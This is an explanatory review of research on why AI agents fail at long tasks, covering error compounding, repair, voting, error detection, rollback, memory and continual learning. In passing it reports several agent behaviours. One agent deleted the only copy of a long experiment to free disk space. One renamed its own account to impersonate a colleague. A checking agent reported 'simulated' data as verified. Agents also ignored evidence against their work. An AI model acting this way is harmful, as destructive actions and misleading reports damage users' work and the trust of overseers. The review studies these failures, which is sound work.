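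The agreement between repeated runs is harder to dismiss. Zhao cites a count by Nguyen and Fithian in which 83% of METR's sets of repeated runs either all succeeded or all failed, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent. GPT-5 shows the same pattern on many tasks near its horizon. Random slips would make an agent succeed on some attempts and fail on others. An agent that fails a task every time probably cannot do some part of it, and making fewer slips elsewhere would not help. Chen and colleagues consider it an open question whether any general theory can predict reliability on long tasks, and so far a single error rate is clearly not enough.

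### What repair would change

The simple model treats every error as fatal, but the team in the billing project made a serious error and still delivered correct invoices. Let e be the chance of an error at each step and r the share of errors that the agent repairs. A step then goes wrong for good with probability e(1 − r), and the chance of finishing is

success = (1 − e(1 − r))^n

For a job of 1,000 steps with an error rate of 1%, repair makes an enormous difference:

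| Share of errors repaired | Chance of finishing |
|---|---|
| None | 0.004% |
| 90% | 37% |
| 99% | 90% |

Repairing 90% of errors helps as much as preventing 90% of them. Repair does not always require a better model, because a failed test or an invoice total that doesn't add up can reveal an error the model would not have noticed alone.

Repairing a fixed share of mistakes lengthens the half-life, though, without flattening the curve, because the 80% horizon stays at 0.32 of the 50% horizon. People's flatter curve therefore does not show that they repair a larger share of their mistakes. Repair would produce that curve only if people got better at it as the task went on, and a mix of different people and tasks explains the same curve without any repair.

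The formula also assumes that repairs come in time and introduce no new errors. An average repair rate of 90% may cover two different kinds of mistake. In the billing project, an agent might fix every date that the new database rejects, because the database reports an error. The same agent might never notice the missing January discount, because the converted invoices look normal. Better handling of dates would raise r, but the invoices would still be wrong.

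### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

Sinha and colleagues tested whether the error rate stays constant, using a task that required no planning or outside knowledge. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned a number between −99 and 99 to common five-letter words. In each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn, but the best of the models tested this way, Qwen3-32B, had a less than even chance of getting through 15 turns without an error. If its accuracy had stayed at 99% per turn, its chance would not have fallen below even until turn 69.

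Accuracy on each new turn fell as the conversation grew, even though Sinha and colleagues did not count a correct addition to a wrong total as a new error. To find out why, they replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones, some deliberately wrong. With an error-free history, accuracy at turn 100 was still somewhat below its starting value, so length alone had some effect. Accuracy fell further as the history contained more errors. They call this self-conditioning, and suggest that a model trained to continue text with whatever is most likely to come next will continue a history full of mistakes with more mistakes.

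Larger models still had this problem. DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 handled an error-free history of 100 turns almost perfectly, but did worse when the history contained errors. Training models to write out their reasoning before answering did help. At turn 100, versions of Qwen3 trained this way were as accurate after a history of only wrong answers as after a correct one. Their reasoning did not refer back to earlier answers, which may explain the result. Removing the history also helped models that answered directly.

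Models that reason before answering are now standard, so self-conditioning in this form is probably a weakness of older models rather than an explanation of current failures. But the experiment doesn't show that mistakes have stopped spreading. A model that adds the next number correctly despite its earlier mistakes still ends up with the wrong total. In the billing project, a faulty customer table would stay in the database whether or not the model could see the steps that produced it.

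Reasoning also increased how much a model could do in a single turn. Without it, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not reliably add more than about six numbers at once. In September 2025, Sinha and colleagues reported the longest sums that reasoning models got right at least 80% of the time:

| Model | Numbers added in one turn |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 |
| Grok 4 | 384 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 |

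These are not horizons for real work. Sinha and colleagues describe success on their task as necessary but not sufficient for long real-world jobs, and note that a long sum can be split into parts. METR would therefore not count the sum as a long task, since it treats 1,000 separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times.

A later paper, *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026), tests steps that depend on one another. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b computes MD5, a standard procedure that turns a file into a short fingerprint, through 196 tool calls. A wrong intermediate value normally makes the fingerprint wrong. One copy of the model keeps track of the procedure and passes each calculation to three other copies, which start without any history. The majority answer is used. The copies sometimes make mistakes when reducing a large sum to the permitted range, but voting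 removes enough of these errors for the models to compute the fingerprint without an exact calculator.

### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) applies voting to a much longer task. Its system, MAKER, solved the 20-disc Towers of Hanoi puzzle in 1,048,575 moves without a mistake. The puzzle requires moving a stack of discs between three pegs, one disc at a time, without ever placing a larger disc on a smaller one. MAKER asks a model for one small step at a time and keeps collecting answers until one leads every other by a set margin of k votes. This rule is based on the sequential probability ratio test, a statistical method that keeps sampling until the evidence is strong enough to decide.

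Suppose k is 3 and the answers arrive in the order A, B, A, A, A. After four answers, A is ahead by only two votes. The fifth answer puts A ahead by three, so MAKER accepts it.

How reliable this is depends on how often the model is right. Take a model that is right 90% of the time and, in the worst case, always gives the same wrong answer when it errs. For every sequence of votes that ends with the right answer k ahead, there is a mirror image that ends with the wrong answer k ahead. The first sequence has k more right votes than wrong ones, which makes it 9^k times as likely. The odds that the vote picks the right answer are therefore 9^k to 1, with these results for a task of a million steps:

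| Required lead k | Chance of a wrong step | Chance that all million steps are right | Average answers per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 in 730 | Practically zero | 3.7 |
| 6 | 1 in 530,000 | 15% | 7.5 |
| 7 | 1 in 4.8 million | 81% | 8.7 |
| 8 | 1 in 43 million | 98% | 10 |

With voting, an agent that gets one step in ten wrong can complete a million-step task almost every time, at about ten times the cost of asking once per step. The winning answer's required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a much longer task needs only slightly more votes per step. If small independent errors were all that kept agents from finishing large projects, voting would be a practical and fairly cheap solution.

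But the method works only if someone has already divided the task into small steps. This is possible for the Towers of Hanoi because it has a known procedure, and the next move can be worked out from the current position of the discs. Each step must also have one clearly right answer and produce answers the system can compare. Two programs can both be correct without sharing a line of code, so counting identical answers would not work for software.

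Voting also works only if the errors are independent. If the model gives a particular wrong answer 60% of the time on one step, and a lead of eight votes is required, the system will choose that answer about 96% of the time. One such step in a million is enough to ruin the result. Sinha and colleagues found that majority voting made little difference to how many numbers their models could add, so voting doesn't always help much, even on simple arithmetic.

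Parts of the billing migration meet these conditions. Converting 40,000 customer records is repetitive work with answers that a program can compare, and voting could catch an occasional wrong date. But it would not catch the missing discount, because if nobody has told the model about the clerk's January routine, every copy will leave the discount out.

METR's example of a task lasting several hours is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. Nobody can write out the steps of such a task in advance, and a fresh copy of the model would need the history of earlier fixes, whereas MAKER's voters don't need the history of earlier steps.

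## Do agents notice and repair their own mistakes?

In the billing project, the conversion dropped a discount for 900 customers, but the team caught the mistake before any of them received a wrong invoice. The repair took six steps:

| Step | In the billing project |
|---|---|
| Contrary evidence appears | The old and new invoice totals differ by 0.2% |
| Somebody sees it | The project lead reads through the mismatches |
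| She takes it as a sign of error | She distrusts a total that looks good enough |
| She finds the source | The accounts share a prefix, and she recalls the clerk's remark |
| The team undoes the damage | It corrects the conversion of those accounts |
| The team replans | It repeats the comparison before switching over |

An agent can fail at any of these steps, and the remedy depends on which one. A better comparison can help an agent that never notices the mismatches, but not one that notices them and carries on anyway.

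### After the first mistake

*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examines 2,518 agent runs step by step. In 565 runs, agents worked on real software projects; in 1,851, they carried out tasks by typing commands in a Linux terminal; and in 102, they analysed biological data. The paper calls the terminal tasks "computer use", although the agents did not click through windows.

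In the study, a step counts as a mistake if it meets three conditions. The agent has to make a decision that changes something, so reading a file does not count. The decision has to be wrong given the evidence the agent had at the time. It also has to lead away from any path that could still solve the task. Two annotators independently looked for the first mistake in every run, and a third settled disagreements. Measured by Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the first two annotators' agreement was 0.77 on whether a run contained a mistake and 0.73 on where it was.

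Agents solved the task in 343 (30.5%) of the runs with an identifiable first mistake. In 38.5% of such runs, the agent's later reasoning never acknowledged the mistake. When agents did notice, an error message had usually prompted them. When nothing was visibly broken, they caught the mistake in only about one run in seven. These rates exclude another 588 runs, which failed without a single decisive mistake.

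The 30.5% depends heavily on the mix of tasks, since nearly three quarters of the runs come from the terminal, where recovery is rare. Most of the models in the software and terminal runs date from 2025, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Rahman and colleagues call the recovery and detection results directional. The figure cannot be used as r in the repair formula because it counts rescued runs, not repaired mistakes.

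Mistakes tend to come in clusters. After a correct step, the next step was wrong 3.0% of the time in software tasks and 5.3% in terminal tasks. After a wrong step, those rates rose to 40.4% and 58.1%, about 14 and 11 times as high. Earlier mistakes probably cause some of the later ones, but, as with METR's curves, a mix of easy and hard tasks would produce part of the effect even if they caused none.

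The same figures show that streaks of wrong steps are short. If 40.4% of wrong steps are followed by another wrong step, the average streak lasts 1 / (1 − 0.404), or about 1.7 steps. In the terminal, it lasts about 2.4 steps. Agents therefore soon return to steps that are correct in themselves, even though the task often stays broken. This fits the finding that about 84% of failed software and terminal runs end on a step that looks correct. An agent that had dropped the January discount could still convert the remaining accounts properly and write a tidy final report.

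### Errors with and without a signal

Software agents recovered far more often than terminal agents, although they noticed fewer of their mistakes. Their reasoning overlooked the first mistake in 76% of cases, yet they solved the task 72% of the time. Terminal agents usually noticed that something was wrong but solved the task only 19% of the time. Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to feedback. In software work, tests expose errors that the agent's reasoning has missed and confirm when they are fixed. Terminal tasks offer less such feedback, so an agent may know that something is wrong but not whether its fix worked.

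This is plausible, but Rahman and colleagues did not vary the feedback while keeping the tasks the same, so the software mistakes may have been easier to repair. In both groups, agents that noticed their first mistake recovered about as often as those that did not, within two percentage points, so noticing did little for recovery in these runs. The pattern appeared under all four harnesses, so a badly designed harness is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

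Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, varied how clearly errors were signalled. He gave six models 24 tasks in simulated services, such as travel booking and share trading, and made one tool call go wrong at a chosen point. Some calls returned an explicit error, such as a timeout, while others returned a plausible but wrong value, such as a number off by 20% to 60% or a list missing one item.

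| What the tool returned | How often the agent treated the result as a problem |
|---|---|
| An explicit error | 91.3% |
| A plausible wrong value | 58.8% |
| A correct result | 26.8% |

In the last row, agents reported a problem in about a quarter of the trials where the call had succeeded, so they would probably have flagged some of the wrong values in the row above without recognising them as wrong. When Kraishan added an instruction to check every result, detection did not change noticeably in the two models he tried it on. Models that reason before answering were 9.3 percentage points less likely to notice a fault than models from the same family that don't. They were 10.4 points more likely to change their next action, but recovered no more often.

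Noticing a fault had at most a weak link with recovery here too. Among trials with the same kind of fault, agents that noticed it recovered somewhat more often, but the link weakened once Kraishan also accounted for the model. His measure of recovery is noisy. He counts an agent as recovered if the simulated service ends in the same state as in a run without a fault, but even two fault-free runs of the same task agreed only 63.3% of the time. An agent also counts as recovered if it tells its user the wrong fuel level but changes nothing in the service.

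None of Kraishan's models is among the strongest of 2026. *ASIWorld* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer ones, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. It put 14 agents, all on the same harness, in a shared survival game for seven hours. Each agent controlled a character that had to find food, make tools, build a shelter and explore dungeons.

Most of these agents eventually recovered from explicit errors. Every agent whose character was starving found food, and every builder whose site the game rejected found a valid one. But recovery could be very inefficient. MiMo-V2.6-Pro, for example, ran into 468 rejections before it placed its building projects.

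The agents did worse when nothing signalled that a step was missing. Five of them built all 37 pieces of a shelter, which took hundreds of actions. The last step was to fit a door lock, which requires two units of wood and one of stone and appears on the same page of the guide as the shelter. Three agents fitted the lock, but Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra moved on to other activities as soon as the counter showed 37 out of 37.

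Lin and colleagues suggest that the counter kept the agents focused on the shelter, while the lock had no counter. But five shelters in one session are very little evidence, and the two agents may have decided that a lock was not worth the trouble. An agent has to respond when the game rejects a building site, but it can leave its door unlocked and carry on. Similarly, in the billing migration, bad dates raise an error but the missing discount does not.

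### Evidence that agents leave unused

Agents sometimes fail to correct a mistake even when they have evidence of it. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, studied 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 68 of them (72%), something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed. Agents acted on that evidence in only seven of the 68. In another 60 (88%), an agent either received the evidence and never mentioned it (41 runs) or acknowledged it but carried on unchanged (19 runs). In one of these 60, a checking agent noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

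Wang and colleagues looked only at failed runs, so the 88% figure does not measure how often agents ignore contrary evidence in general. When an agent uses such evidence to repair its mistake, the run is more likely to succeed and therefore to be excluded. Successful runs may contain just as much contrary evidence, with agents acting on more of it. The figure does show that many of these failures were not due to missing information.

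Wang and colleagues' labels are also less certain than those of Rahman and colleagues. The runs come from older systems, in collections that other researchers published in 2025, and Claude annotated them. Wang and colleagues report no human check of the labels as a whole, but they did compare where Claude placed the origin of the failure with the step that human annotators had called decisive. The two were within one step of each other in 59% of the 88 runs that had such a human label. The agents did not cause all of the failures. In more than half of the 29 runs from Magentic-One, one of the systems, a content filter stopped the orchestrator, and the harness then gave a final answer that no agent had written.

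### From the symptom to the source

An agent that takes evidence of an error seriously still has to find where the error came from. In the runs that Wang and colleagues studied, errors typically occurred about 18% of the way through, and the resulting failure often became visible much later. By then, the agent may have to search most of its work to find the cause.

The most visible errors are often consequences of earlier ones. Rahman and colleagues used models to sort 6,967 mistakes by type and origin. Faulty actions, such as invalid commands, made up 45% of the mistakes, but only about a third of those actions started a new problem. Reasoning and planning errors accounted for 46% of first mistakes. An agent may therefore fix an invalid command without correcting the false assumption that led to it. Finding the first mistake is also hard for an outside model. Even the best ones that Rahman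 and colleagues tested identified it exactly in fewer than a third of the long software and terminal runs.

Wang and colleagues saw how this affected replanning. Agents responded to a problem in 34 runs, usually by making a new plan or trying again, but no response fully removed the error. Typically the agent changed its next action but kept the belief that had caused the problem, so it repeated the same loop in another form. As with the unused evidence, this is a sample of failures, which is bound to make repair look less successful than it is.

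Wang and colleagues describe a run in a simulated software company that shows several of these problems at once. An agent has to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where to find some code. It opens the user administration page and renames its own account "Alex Turner". It then sends a question addressed to Alex to a different colleague and waits 81 turns without getting an answer. Asking again would not help, because the agent has not detected that its message went to the wrong person. Even if it worked out what had gone wrong, it would have to restore the account's name as well as send a new message.

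### What rollback can undo

The usual way to undo damage is to roll back, which means returning to a checkpoint, a saved copy of the files, data and notes from a particular moment. An agent could save a checkpoint of the new database before converting the customer records. If every date turned out wrong, it could restore the database and try again.

A rollback also restores any mistake the agent made before the checkpoint. Wang and colleagues judged that returning the agents to the state just before the error would have been enough in 35 of their 95 runs. In 56, the fault was in something like the plan or the task description, so the agents would have restarted with the same fault. They based this on the records, without rerunning the agents from a checkpoint. A model can choose differently on a second attempt, so some of the 56 might have gone better. But METR's repeated runs of the same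 task mostly all succeed or all fail, which suggests that many would not have.

Checkpoints are also limited to what the agent's own system controls. Restoring a billing database does not remove an invoice from a customer's inbox or bring back money that a bank has already sent to someone else. The company can issue a refund or apologise, but these are new actions, and the customer has still read the first message. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah et al., 2026) therefore distinguishes between reversible effects, effects that a later action can compensate for, and irreversible effects.

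Rollback can even make things worse. If it removes the agent's own record of a payment, the agent may pay again. Wang and colleagues note that this can happen with current checkpoint software. Conventional software often prevents this with an idempotency key, a label on each request that lets the receiver recognise and ignore repeats. This method is less reliable with agents because the model writes the request afresh each time. If the software computes the key from the text of the request, a small change in wording produces a new key, and the receiver treats the second payment as new.

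A lost confirmation causes the same problem without any rollback. Suppose a bank makes a transfer, but the connection fails before its reply arrives. The agent sees only a timeout, so it can't tell whether the money has gone. Sah and colleagues simulated such failures in 12 office workflows, with software that repeated a failed call up to three times. They counted only tasks that the agent could complete when nothing went wrong. The combined recovery rate for Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2 was 78% when the connection failed before the change took effect, but only 21% when it failed afterwards. Of all trials with the later failure, 58% produced a duplicate effect, such as a second charge.

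The size of that drop is uncertain, with a 95% interval of 28 to 85 percentage points, because the study used only 12 workflows. Part of the problem also came from the software around the model, which contained the rule to repeat failed calls. When Sah and colleagues made every service recognise repeated requests, recovery after a lost confirmation rose to 97%.

Changes that stopped halfway were harder to repair. On four workflows where this could happen, repeating the call never worked. Checking the state of the service before retrying worked 26% of the time, because it always succeeded on one workflow and never on the other three. In one of those three, a lock file left by the interrupted operation blocked any further attempt. An agent that can see a job is half done may still lack a safe way to finish or reverse it.

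Agents can also cause irreversible damage while repairing something else. In one run that Rahman and colleagues describe, an agent was building a software project when the disk filled up. The agent noticed the error message, identified the full disk as the cause, and freed space by deleting the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment. This destroyed weeks of computation, but the build then succeeded and the test scored the run as solved.

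Of the roughly 1,150 runs that counted as solved, between 3 and 14 (at most about 1%) contained an irreversible, destructive action, depending on which of two models judged the records. Across all runs, solved and failed, one of the judges flagged 65 unsafe actions, and in 97% of them the agent had not acknowledged any risk. A search for dangerous commands would have missed 77% of the 65. Whether deleting a directory is harmless usually depends on what is in it and whether another copy exists.

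### How people compare

Kraishan compares his results to research on automation, in which human operators accept a machine's wrong output because nothing about it looks wrong. An agent behaves in much the same way when it trusts a plausible number from a tool.

It is much harder to say whether people or agents catch more of their own mistakes. Studies of proofreading and spreadsheet checking usually give people a finished document and ask them to look for errors. Kraishan's agents had to notice a wrong value in the middle of another task, without knowing that anyone had planted one. Studies of slips, such as typing errors, do concern people's own mistakes, but people often correct these within moments, whereas a flawed plan can go unnoticed for weeks. So detection rates from these studies are not a fair benchmark for the 30.5% recovery rate or for the 38.5% of runs in which agents never acknowledged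 their first mistake.

None of the agent studies here marked people's mistakes on the same tasks by the same rules. METR has people and agents attempt the same tasks, and Hamilton interprets people's better results on long ones as a sign that they correct more errors. But success rates alone cannot show how many mistakes people made or how many they repaired.

A fair comparison would also need rules for what help each side may use. The project lead noticed the mismatched invoices herself, but she needed the clerk's remark to explain them.

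## What do agents lose by not remembering and learning as people do?

The project lead recalled the clerk's remark when the invoices didn't match, and she converted later batches of data much faster than the first.

Remembering and learning are separate abilities, and an agent can have one without the other. An agent that forgets a remark loses part of the project's state, which includes what people agreed, what the agent has tried and what remains to be done. An agent that needs as much trial and error for a fourth batch of work as for the first has not improved on the job, even if its project records are complete.

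### How a project loses a constraint

Chen and colleagues name three places where a system can keep information for later. The information can stay word for word in the context window, sit in an outside store until the agent retrieves it, or become part of the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Today's agents rely mostly on the first two.

The simplest option is to keep everything in the context window. A window of a million tokens holds roughly 750,000 words, or about fifty hours of reading at 250 words a minute. That is a lot for one task but little for a project that lasts months. Osmani points out that models also get worse as the window fills, well before it is full. So the harness compacts the history and starts to lose details.

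Suppose that the finance director mentions the January discount on the first day of the billing migration, so nobody has to learn about it over lunch. The agent then compacts its history three times:

| Day | What the agent's prompt contains about prices |
|---|---|
| 1, original message | Use the standard price list, except for the 900 accounts we took over, which keep 10% off until 2029. |
| 2, first summary | Standard price list. Exception: 900 accounts keep 10% off until 2029. |
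| 4, second summary | Price rules agreed and built into the conversion script, including exceptions. Batches 1 to 3 done. |
| 7, third summary | Conversion script works. Batches 1 to 6 done. Next: make the script faster, then batches 7 to 9. |

Each summary is a fair and accurate account of the text before it. On day eight, the agent looks for ways to make the script faster. It finds a rule that checks every account against a list of 900, and deletes the rule because nothing in its prompt explains it.

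If each compaction had a 90% chance of keeping a given detail, the detail would survive three compactions 73% of the time and twenty 12% of the time. The real chances vary by detail. A summary will probably keep a rule that it labels as binding, and is more likely to drop one that seems already dealt with. The goal can fade in the same way, which Osmani considers the most common reason long-running agents do things nobody asked for.

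A notes file avoids some of this because the agent can copy a rule into each new session without rewording it. Osmani describes a harness that Anthropic built for software projects, in which a first agent turns the request into a list of features in a file. Each later session works on one feature, runs the tests and adds a progress note. For very long jobs, Anthropic found that summaries were not enough, so the harness closes the session and starts a new one from a structured handoff file.

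For the billing project, such a record could have one row per pricing rule, with the rule's exact wording, the person who stated it, and a test that fails if the script breaks the rule. The test would have caught the deletion on day eight even if the agent never reread the rule. But the record would still lack anything nobody thought to write down.

Retrieval avoids that problem by keeping everything and searching it. A program usually converts each stored passage and the agent's query into lists of numbers called embeddings, then returns the passages whose embeddings are closest to the query's. This finds text on a similar subject, which may not be the text the agent needs. For example, an agent searching for ways to speed up a slow script is unlikely to find a message about discounts, even if it needs that message.

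*AMA-Bench* (2026), a test that asks questions about long records of agents' work, found that existing memory systems failed to capture what had caused what and that their similarity searches lost information. The paper also introduced a memory system that links events by cause. This system beat the others but still got more than two in five questions wrong.

### Having a fact and acting on it

An agent that can correctly answer a question about the past may still not use that fact when it acts. Mishra and Mishra (2026) tested this in *When Does Memory Help?* with series of four to six sessions. In one session, for example, a customer agrees on a partial refund but tells the agent not to pay it yet. A later session may change the amount. In another, the customer asks for the agreed refund without repeating the amount. A program has already checked that the agent can find the amount only in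 its memory.

Without memory, agents never succeeded on these tasks, which only confirms that the test leaks no answers. It is more informative to compare different kinds of memory on facts that had changed since the agent first heard them:

| What the agent received from earlier sessions | Success on changed facts, range over three kinds of work |
|---|---|
| Full transcripts | 95–100% |
| A store of facts that overwrites old values | 75–100% |
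| A summary that a model rewrites after each session | 70–100% |
| The fact store plus retrieved passages | 50–80% |
| Retrieved passages | 35–70% |

Retrieval returned the old and new amounts side by side, with nothing to show which was newer. Combining retrieval with the fact store brought back outdated values that the store had removed. Rewritten summaries did well because each new version tended to keep the latest value. Their success is consistent with the billing example because the test covered only a handful of short sessions, which contain too little to crowd a refund out of the summary. The short test also favored full transcripts, which would not fit in the window after months of work.

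The agents also failed to use facts they had. In 55 cases where a fact had changed, retrieval put the correct value in the agent's prompt, but the agent acted on it in only 30. In some of the other 25, it may have picked the outdated value. Even with clean transcripts, agents failed to use all the facts they needed in up to half of the tasks that combined several facts.

These failure rates are probably slightly too high. A person checked 100 cases and disagreed with the automatic scoring in seven. In all seven, the agent had used the value, usually in a different format. Most of the runs used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model from 2025, but a brief check with Claude Sonnet 5 showed the same pattern.

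Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Remember When It Matters*, tried to stop agents from leaving facts unused in longer tasks. Their system adds a second agent, which reads the last eight messages, stores requirements, discoveries and failed attempts, and decides at each step whether to send the working agent a reminder. In one simulated airline case, a customer claimed Gold status, but the records showed an ordinary membership. The agent working alone paid compensation on the customer's word. When the memory agent was added, it reminded the working agent to rely on the records.

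Wu and colleagues compared the same working agents with and without this help, on command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench 2.0) and simulated customer service (τ²-Bench). Claude Opus 4.6 played the memory agent throughout:

| Working agent | Test | Alone | With memory agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Command line | 37.6% | 45.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Command line | 43.5% | 45.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Customer service | 55.0% | 61.8% |
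| Claude Opus 4.6 | Customer service | 66.2% | 68.7% |

The stronger model gained much less. On the command-line test, it completed two more tasks out of 85, which could easily be luck.

Memory may not explain most of the average gain. In a separate comparison on customer service, Wu and colleagues removed the store, so that the second agent could comment only on recent messages. Claude Sonnet 4.5 still scored 60.8%, compared with 61.2% with the store and 55.0% without the second agent. Advice from a stronger model apparently helped almost as much without memory as with it. On the airline tasks, however, Sonnet scored 68% alone, 62% with advice but no store, and 78% with both. It completed eight more of the 50 tasks when the advice came with memory, so memory may well matter where success depends on applying a rule from much earlier.

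### Do agents break down because they forget?

If agents failed at long tasks mainly because they forget, forgetting should account for a growing share of failures as tasks get longer. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) claim to have found this pattern. They lengthened tasks on websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robot arms by inserting steps or joining several tasks together. Of the 3,132 runs they collected, 1,995 failed, and they used a model to sort the failures by cause.

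According to Wang and colleagues, forgetting and poor sub-planning, which means splitting a goal into the wrong parts or putting them in the wrong order, become dominant as tasks get longer. But the shares they publish are broken down by model and by type of task, not by length:

| Cause of failure | GPT-5-mini | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Planning errors | 64.9% | 46.5% |
| Memory limits (information no longer available) | 18.3% | 2.2% |
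| Memory limits, forgotten constraints and false assumptions combined | 20.8% | 6.6% |

These figures support the claim that planning errors are common, but they cannot show that the mix of errors changes with length. Forgotten constraints can account for at most about 2.5% of GPT-5-mini's failures and 4.4% of Claude's. Wang and colleagues define these as instructions that no longer affect the agent's choices, though they are often still in the context window.

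The paper also reports its results inconsistently. Its main text puts the combined group in the last row at 27.5% of all failures, but no average of 20.8% and 6.6% can be that high. A figure caption attributes the same results to two older models.

The study may still undercount forgetting because its labels tend to record the immediate cause of a failure. If an agent forgets a constraint and then makes a bad plan, the failure may be labelled as bad planning. In *OSWORLD 2.0*, where lost details are easier to trace, agents often lose constraints from the start of a task.

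The robot tasks suggest that agents can fail more often on longer tasks even without forgetting anything. GPT-5 models' success rate fell from 93% on the shortest tasks to 41%, 26% and then 7% as the tasks grew longer. The agent wrote its whole plan all at once, before the simulated arms moved, so it had no long history to forget. The model that sorted the failures classified 94.9% of the robot-task failures as planning failures.

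An older test, *Vending-Bench*, examined whether agents break down around the time their context window fills. Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs, a company that tests agents, introduced it in 2025. An agent starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine, ordering stock by email, setting prices and paying a fee of $2 a day. It sees only about the last 30,000 tokens of its history but can save notes and search them.

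Every model failed in some runs. Agents misread delivery dates, forgot orders or got stuck in strange loops. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet decided that the business had closed, then tried to report the continuing daily fee to the FBI as a crime. Backlund and Petersson found no clear relationship between the day an agent stopped making sales and the day its context window filled up, and concluded that memory limits were not the cause.

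That conclusion is slightly too strong. Forgetting an order does no harm until the delivery is due, so the damage could come long after the context window has filled. But the result is still evidence against the idea that agents work well until the window is full and then collapse.

Newer models rarely break down like this. On *Vending-Bench 2*, a later version that simulates a full year, Claude Opus 4.5 turned $500 into about $5,000, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached about $8,000 in early 2026. Andon Labs estimated that a good strategy could earn about $63,000, so an agent can stay coherent for a year and still run the business badly. When Anthropic had Claude run a real office shop, the first month went poorly, but Osmani reports that a second phase went much better.

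### Improving on the job

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, thinks a lack of learning holds agents back more than a lack of memory for facts. Continual learning is lasting improvement from experience gained while working. Patel calls its absence a huge problem in his 2025 essay *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do almost any mental work people do).

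Patel spent about a hundred hours trying to get language models to help with his podcast, for example by tidying transcripts and picking clips. He found them decent at these short tasks but could not train them as he would a person. He could only rewrite their instructions, whereas an employee tries something, sees what went wrong, and adjusts in many small ways.

His analogy is a saxophone lesson in which a student plays one note badly and has to leave. The teacher writes down what went wrong and hands the notes to the next student, who has never played either. Nobody learns the saxophone this way, however good the notes are.

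The analogy is strongest for skills that are hard to put into words and weaker for much office work, where a written rule can help immediately. After the first batch of billing data, an agent could note that the old system stores dates as the number of days since 1 January 1980. It can read this note in any later session and convert the next batch correctly. The agent can also save the conversion script as a skill, a reusable procedure that it loads when a similar task comes up. The analyst's habit of distrusting a total that looks good enough is harder to pass on. A note could include an instruction to read the mismatches, but the agent would still have to decide when to stop.

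The *Continual Learning Exam* describes both kinds of learning with one formula:

(θ′, s′) = U(θ, s, e)

Here θ is the model's weights, s is what the harness stores outside the weights, such as notes and skills, and e is new experience. The update U turns the old θ and s into new ones, marked with a dash. When an agent saves the rule about dates, s changes but θ does not.

The *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) tests agents whose weights are fixed but which are allowed to keep notes and skills from one task to the next. It has 120 tasks, each with five linked assignments that experts based on their own work. In one task, an agent lists the bug fixes that a chip design is missing, then uses that list to investigate a faulty counter, adapt the fixes, prepare a security review and write a notice for customers. The agent must pass each assignment to reach the next, and to pass it must meet every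 requirement on a checklist that averages 27 items.

The best system, Claude Opus 5 in Anthropic's Claude Code harness, passed 47.7% of the levels, even with feedback and a second try after each failure. It finished all five levels in 28 of the 120 tasks. Since an early failure counts as a failure on every later level too, the overall score hides how the agent did on the levels it reached:

| Level | Tasks that reached it | Passed |
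|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 86% |
| 2 | 103 | 66% |
| 3 | 68 | 69% |
| 4 | 47 | 85% |
| 5 | 40 | 70% |

The table shows no steady decline after the second level, but this does not establish that the agent learned. Later levels have longer checklists, and only the tasks that suited the agent got that far. Measuring the benefit of what an agent retains would require running the same tasks with its notes wiped each time. The exam was designed to measure learning, but its paper describes this comparison without reporting results, so it is still unclear how much the agent learns.

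Written lessons can also be wrong. Osmani warns that an agent may learn a shortcut from a few unusual cases and then apply it everywhere. In the billing project, an agent whose first three batches contained no special prices might write down that the price check is unnecessary.

Another reply to Patel is that models already learn within a session, and long enough sessions could make up for fixed weights. Patel agrees that a model often improves during a conversation, but objects that it loses this understanding when the session ends. He expects summaries to preserve it poorly outside programming. Larger windows would delay the loss, but fifty hours of reading is a small part of the analyst's six years at the company, and an agent may not use a fact even when it is in the window.

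Developers could also retrain their models often on records of agents' work. This could teach a model how common billing programs store dates, since many companies face that problem. It would help less with the January discount, which matters to only one firm. That firm would have to share its records, perhaps with a developer that also serves its rivals, and the improved model might arrive months after the migration.

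METR's time horizons grew from about one hour to about twelve in a year without any model updating its weights on the job. This also complicates Patel's argument, because agents clearly do not need continual learning to handle longer tasks of that kind. But METR's tasks come with the information a newcomer needs, so the results are weak evidence about work that depends on years of experience inside one company. The disagreement is largely about how much of a job's value comes from knowledge gained through such experience, and how much of that knowledge can be written down.

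### Why a few experiences rarely improve the weights

A model that learned from trillions of words cannot simply learn from one more project, because the same weights serve many skills and changing them for one can damage another. Researchers demonstrated this in small neural networks in 1989 and call it catastrophic forgetting, or catastrophic interference.

A model with just two weights, a and b, is enough to show the effect. It predicts

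y = a × x + b × z

and starts with both weights at 1. It already handles one case correctly: when x and z are both 1, the answer should be 2. Now it meets a new case, in which x is 1, z is 0 and the answer should be 3. Training on the new case alone raises a to 3 and leaves b unchanged, since b is multiplied by zero. The new case is now right, but the old one gives 4. Setting a to 3 and b to −1 would get both right, but the training has no reason to move b unless it sees the old case again.

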